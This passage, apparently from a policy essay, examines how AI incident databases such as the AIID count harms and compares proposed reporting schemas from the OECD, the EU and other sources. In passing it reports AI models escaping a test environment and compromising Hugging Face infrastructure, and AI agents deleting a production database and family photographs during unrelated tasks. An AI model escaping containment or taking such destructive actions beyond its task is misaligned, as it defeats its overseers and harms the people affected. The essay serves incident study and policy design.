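The last term equals one if the tracker records the same proportion of events in both years. A tracker that misses 99% of harms can therefore show the correct trend if it misses 99% every year.

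A biased count shows the correct growth rate only if the bias is a constant proportion of the true count rather than a constant number. Suppose a tracker adds 50 false records every year while its true records rise from 100 to 200. Its total rises from 150 to 250, an increase of 67%, although the number of real incidents has doubled.

A changing mix of harms can break the condition even if the chance of recording each kind stays the same. If a tracker records 10% of deepfake scams and 1% of unfair loan refusals, it will hold 110 records when there are 1,000 of each. If scams rise to 1,500 and refusals fall to 500, it will hold 155 records, a 41% increase, although the total number of harms has not changed. This is a serious problem for AI trackers because the mix of harms has moved towards deepfakes, which produce a video that journalists can show.

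The probability that an incident is recorded can also rise or fall over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that growing public interest brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger, in which case the AIID's count would understate the growth in harm. This is plausible for chatbot errors, which rarely make the news now, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

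Editors' time may also limit the count. The AIID added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months and 109 in the three after that. These steady totals could reflect steady harm from AI, or the number of records that a small team can write. If the team can manage only about 100 a quarter, a rise in harms would lower the probability that each one is recorded and leave the count level. The count rose to 148 in the next quarter, which included the Kosovo search.

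Abraham and colleagues tested the assumption of stable bias by comparing the AIID's monthly incidents involving autonomous vehicles with the collisions that companies had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles between 2019 and early 2025. The AIID had up to four incidents a month, and the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. They also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two sets of phases agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

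The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID, because its series included Tesla's driver-assistance crashes and some events outside California. Monthly counts this small also vary a lot by chance, and yearly counts might match better. Still, an analyst using only the AIID would have missed most of the changes in the official record, including one in 2023 that probably reflects the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

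Abraham and colleagues also found that the AIID's count of these incidents was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to decline. The decline could easily be due to chance, but when an industry is growing, it makes sense to check the mileage before concluding from a flat count that nothing has improved.

### Lower bounds and early warnings

Raw counts are most useful for claims that do not depend on the share of harms that gets recorded. For example, a count gives a lower bound, because the true number of harms can't be smaller than the number documented. The bound can be very weak, as with a dozen AIID records against an estimated 4 million harmful chatbot replies, but it still shows that the harm happens. People who work on AI risk in government told Mengesha and colleagues that even a minimum would help them with risk assessments.

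A count is a valid lower bound only if each record covers a separate, real harm. Analysts need to remove duplicates and general stories, and to remember that the AIID records allegations without ruling on them, as Atherton and McGregor state. Estimates of how many people each record covers are even less reliable. For 21 AIID records of deepfake investment scams in 2025, a language model estimated that between 23 and 970,166 people were harmed, and only the lower figure is a sensible minimum.

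Records can also serve as early warnings, because a few similar cases may reveal a new way that AI systems fail. In early 2026 the AIID added four incidents in which an AI agent deleted something important while doing another task. One agent erased a company's production database, and another deleted 15 years of family photographs. Developers did not need to know how often such failures occur to decide that an agent should ask before deleting files.

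However, the warning may come late. The AIID's count of deepfake incidents stayed low until it surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues found that the underlying change had begun in March 2022. They could see this only in hindsight, and the popularity of software on the code-sharing site GitHub is a crude measure of use. Reading new records as they arrive probably gives better warning than waiting for the count to rise.

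### Comparing years and companies

Aviation safety experts have long separated learning from incident reports from using them to measure how often incidents happen. NASA collects voluntary reports of safety problems from pilots and others. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says these reports can't provide a total frequency or a stable trend. Analysts still use them to study how things go wrong.

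Comparisons between companies are even less reliable than comparisons between years, because every term in the decomposition can differ. Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. This does not show that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because hundreds of millions of people use them every week. In 2025 the companion app Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users, while ChatGPT ended the year with about 19 times as many weekly users. Even if ChatGPT appeared in five times as many self-harm records as Character.AI, it would still have far fewer per user.

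Journalists also pay more attention to some companies than to others, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases over-represent incidents from large, English-speaking companies. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so a ranking of developers would leave those incidents out.

A ranking by number of records can hide the scale of a single episode. In early 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok was producing an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour, many of them of real women and children, according to Booth. At that rate, Grok would have produced as many images in about 15 minutes as the AIID has incident numbers. Yet the whole episode could count for less in such a ranking than a few unrelated chatbot errors by a competitor.

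Incident counts can be compared fairly only between companies that have the same duty to report incidents and that also publish how much people use their products. Robotaxi operators in California meet both conditions because they must report their collisions and mileage to the state, but chatbot companies meet neither.

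## One shared scheme or several

More of these comparisons would be possible if all regulators and trackers used the same definitions and form. Countries could also pool their records, which would make smaller changes detectable. A yearly count of ten has to more than double before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If five countries with counts of that size pooled their records, a rise from 50 to about 73, or 46%, would be enough. Pooling helps most with rare failures, because a single country may see only one case in several years. But it works only if all five countries define the category the same way. If one of them began to count research demonstrations, the pooled total could rise without any new harm.

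A shared scheme would also benefit companies. A firm whose product fails in several countries could prepare one report instead of several, and could find out in advance whether it has to report at all. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) add that countries should agree on a format before they build their reporting systems, because aligning those systems afterwards would be expensive.

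### Three proposed forms

Perset and colleagues, who wrote that framework for the OECD, collected 88 possible criteria from the AIID, AIM, the OECD's AI classification scheme and its product recalls portal. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others they considered useful. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

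The date and the country are optional, although the framework is meant to make international comparison possible. Three of the mandatory fields require judgement. For severity, a submitter chooses from "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". Severity was also the label on which MIT's two experts agreed least. The field for the system's link to the incident offers "overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option, so an incident in which a patient trusted a chatbot too much could get the same label as a fraud.

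One reason to keep the compulsory part short is that a member of the public may not know when a system first caused harm. Perset and colleagues also expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory. It would still be better to require the date and country and accept "unknown" as an answer.

Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene, who work at Indian government institutes, propose a 30-field schema in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*. Four of the fields are for submission details that would not be public. By their comparison, the AIID has seven of the other 26 fields and AIAAIC has 18, but the two databases share only five: an identifier, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Neither has fields for the system's version, the severity, the cause, or harm to property, mental health or human rights. The comparison somewhat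 understates what the AIID records, because it leaves out the taxonomies that cover some of these subjects for part of the database.

Agarwal and Nene also propose a taxonomy for telecommunications, energy and similar networks. They rate a major nationwide outage or a complete system failure as "critical" and a brief slowdown as "low". These ratings suit a network operator but can't be used to rank a wrongful arrest. Agarwal and Nene defend the specialised categories by arguing that a general taxonomy may miss what matters in these sectors, and so they concede part of the case for having several schemes.

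The EU's form is for companies with a legal duty to report. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has eight boxes for the kind of incident, such as death, harm to property or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. The provider describes the event and its causes in free text. The form also has fields for the software version and the "estimated number of users affected". If a hiring tool unfairly rejects women, the user is arguably the employer, so a provider could enter "1" even if the tool had harmed thousands of applicants.

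| | OECD framework | Agarwal and Nene's schema | EU draft template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | Anyone who submits to the database | Usually the provider |
| Date of incident | Optional | Included | Included |
| Place | Optional | Included | Country of the authority that receives the report |
| Severity | Mandatory, five levels | Included, with levels only for infrastructure | No scale |
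| Cause | Mandatory choice of the AI's link to the incident | Included | Free text |
| Number of people harmed | Optional | No separate field | Users affected |

In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission promises alignment with the OECD framework "wherever possible", but analysts would have to read and label the free text in EU reports before comparing them with others. According to the guidance, the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A chart of deaths based on AI Act reports would therefore leave out patients killed by such devices, and an analyst would have to add them from reports made under medical-device law.

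Neither the guidance nor the template is final. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026, says the Commission had not published the final guidance. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes both documents as drafts and ties the start of the reporting duty to the postponed dates for high-risk systems, the first of which is in December 2027. The Commission has already issued a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its fields follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Even this one law will therefore produce two sets of reports in different formats.

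A shared form also does not settle who must fill it in. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told European regulators about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

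### Why the AIID hosts several taxonomies

The AIID took the opposite approach from the start. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database offers no "canonical source of truth" because reasonable parties can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. The AIID therefore keeps several reports on an incident and lets several organisations label it.

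Agarwal and Nene's examples support this view. They object that AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one, since no AI application caused either. But a researcher studying the environmental harms of AI would want both included. Agarwal and Nene also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models fits the OECD's definition of an incident. Yet that definition covers the development of AI and breaches of intellectual property law, so the case could well fit if the allegations are true. A shared definition would reduce such disagreements but not end them.

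Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments must eventually reconcile their definitions, because a definition determines what a company is obliged to do, but that taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, such as why an incident happened and what harm it did. This is right about the law, where a company needs to know in advance which events count as incidents. Research trackers can instead record the facts that each definition depends on. If a record states whether harm occurred and what prevented it, a blocked voice-clone transfer can count as an incident under the AIID's rules and as a hazard under the OECD's.

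Reporting systems also have different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and lists seven features that designers must choose, including the policy goal, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. A regulator has to know a company's name to fine it, but a programme that collects near misses so that others can learn from them may receive more reports if companies can report anonymously.

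The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for deciding which new taxonomies to accept. A new taxonomy should be relevant to the database's incidents without largely duplicating an existing one. The people applying it should have established expertise, and its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes. It should have neither too many categories nor too few, and it should avoid political bias and blame. Its licence must be compatible with the database's, and the taxonomy should be machine-readable.

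The policy is weakest on comparability. The AIID prefers organisations that will keep labelling new incidents but does not require this, and it says only that a taxonomy should "ideally" be mappable to the others. The requirement for expertise also has a drawback, because a trade union or a group of benefit claimants might notice harms that researchers miss but would find it harder to meet the AIID's preference for academic validation.

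### How each side answers the other

The best objection to a single scheme is that everyone using it would have the same gaps in their data. If every country had adopted the AIID version of the CSET taxonomy, no country's charts would have had a category for psychological harm. The MIT tracker was able to add one because it did not have to follow that taxonomy.

Supporters of standardisation can reply that a shared scheme can include an "other" option and be revised in new versions. Most lists in the OECD framework have an "other (specify)" option. That option helps only if somebody reads the answers and updates the list, and international agreement is slow. The OECD's expert group discussed the framework at four meetings in 2024, member countries approved it that December, and it came out in March 2025.

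The strongest objection to using several schemes is that nobody finishes the labelling. When the AIID launched the first CSET taxonomy in July 2021, CSET had labelled every incident in the database. By 2024, labels from that taxonomy's successor covered at most 29% of incidents. Incomplete sets of labels are hard to combine, particularly when they cover different years.

This argument was very good five years ago but is much weaker now, because good language models label most fields about as consistently as people do. Applying a fifth taxonomy to the whole AIID now mostly requires writing clear instructions and checking a sample. Translating between taxonomies is still difficult, because "financial loss" describes a harm and "fraud" describes a way of causing it, so neither can replace the other. But an analyst doesn't need a translation if the same record has both labels.

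That makes shared identifiers and basic facts more important to standardise than categories.

### What long forms cost

Even if a form asks every useful question, reporters may not answer them all, and in medicine the answers are often missing. Bergvall and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre scored 3.3 million reports of suspected drug reactions for how completely they covered details such as the patient's age, the outcome and the time between treatment and reaction. In 2014 they reported that only 13% were well documented.

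Long forms probably also reduce the number of reports. In a survey of Australian hospital staff that Evans and colleagues published in 2006, more than half of the doctors cited the time needed to complete the form as a barrier. The researchers later tested a shorter form together with training, feedback and the option to report by phone. Reports rose by about 60 per 10,000 days of inpatient care compared with control hospitals. Because these changes were tested together, the effect of the shorter form alone is unknown, but a 2009 experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak isolated the effect of length in online surveys. Fewer people started or finished a questionnaire when told it would be longer, and answers to questions near the end were shorter and more uniform.

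The evidence from the AIID is less clear. The current CSET taxonomy has 70 criteria by the OECD's count and GMF has 18, yet GMF's coverage in 2024 was slightly lower. Evidently, a short taxonomy that requires technical investigation can take as much effort to apply as a long one.

A form's length can also change the pattern of reports, because some people are more likely to give up than others. A company with a compliance department will finish a 29-field form more often than a teenager harmed by a chatbot. A tracker could ask everybody for a few facts and then contact a random sample of reporters for the rest. Suppose 300 people fill in a short form and 200 would have filled in a long one. Detailed interviews with 50 of the 300 would probably give a better picture of causes than 200 long forms with half the answers missing. The EU lets companies send an incomplete first report and follow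 it up later, which suits organisations that have to investigate anyway.

### Separating facts from labels

Medicine has a partial solution in how it stores drug-safety reports. The ICH's standard electronic format has one field for the reaction in the reporter's own words, another for its MedDRA code and a third for the MedDRA version. If a patient writes "my legs went heavy", a coder might choose a term for weakness. If the drug is later found to damage nerves, the safety team can recode the report from the patient's words. The format also lets a case hold several judgements about causation, each with its source and method, so it can keep both a doctor's judgement and a manufacturer's when they disagree.

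The US Common Formats apply a similar idea to patient safety in hospitals. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed them after a 2005 law encouraged hospitals to share reports confidentially with patient safety organisations. Some questions apply to every event, including whether it reached the patient, was a near miss or was only an unsafe condition. Others cover particular problems, such as falls and medication errors. A later version separates core data for national totals from extra fields for local use.

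The national database that pools these reports did not launch until 2019. That year the health department's inspector general found that requiring the Common Formats had hindered the database, and recommended also accepting other formats. A small core is therefore not enough if hospitals have to rebuild their software to supply it. AI trackers should accept whatever a reporter already has, such as a court filing or a company's own incident report, and fill in the core themselves.

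An AI record of this kind would have three parts. The core would contain an identifier, the date, the place, the system and its version, the organisations involved, whether harm occurred, how many people it affected, and a source for each fact. Any of these could be marked "unknown". The second part would hold the original reports, or at least lasting copies of them. The third would hold the interpretive labels, each with the name of the person or model that applied it, the date, the taxonomy version, the supporting passage and a confidence level. GMF already includes the supporting passage and confidence level. New labels would be added without replacing old ones, so double coding after a rule change would need no special archive.

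The design has drawbacks. Somebody with five sets of labels can pick the one that shows the trend they want, so each tracker should name a default set and put that set's version on every chart. Copyright may prevent a tracker from republishing news articles, victims may want details about themselves removed, and regulators will often have to keep companies' accounts confidential. In those cases, the tracker or regulator could keep the full text privately and relabel it on request. The core is more stable than the labels, but it isn't neutral, because somebody still has to judge what counts as one event and who was harmed.

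### One fraud, recorded in this way

An OECD blog post, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes a fraud that would suit this kind of record. Criminals used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt. They asked for increasingly large sums, and she paid €830,000 in total. The post dates the fraud to "last year", but according to press coverage, the first contact with the victim, who was French, was in February 2023. The core would give 2023 as the start, France as the country, one known victim and a loss of €830,000, and would list the AI system as unknown. It would cite the press for the date, so that readers could see why it differs from the OECD's.

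The labels below are illustrations, and the labellers and dates are invented.

| Scheme | Label | Labeller and date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, AIID version | Tangible harm: financial loss | Editor A, March 2025 | High |
| OECD framework, 2025 | Overreliance and intentional misuse | Editor A, March 2025 | Medium |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Malicious actors: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Model B, June 2025 | High |
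| MIT severity scale, 13 categories | Psychological harm, level unclear | Editor C, November 2026 | Low |

Suppose a regulator in 2028 wants to count losses above €500,000. The regulator can apply this new threshold because the core contains the amount, but couldn't if the record said only "serious financial harm". If the OECD split "overreliance and intentional misuse" into two options, an analyst could reread the account and choose intentional misuse. A researcher studying romance fraud could separate this case from fake investment advertisements, although the MIT taxonomy puts both in the same subdomain.

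Psychological harm would be harder to recode. The OECD's post mentions an emotional toll without describing it, so a severity rating would need better evidence, perhaps from an interview with the victim. The post also does not name the software that made the videos. If no other source names it, a later analyst could not assign the case to a developer under any taxonomy.
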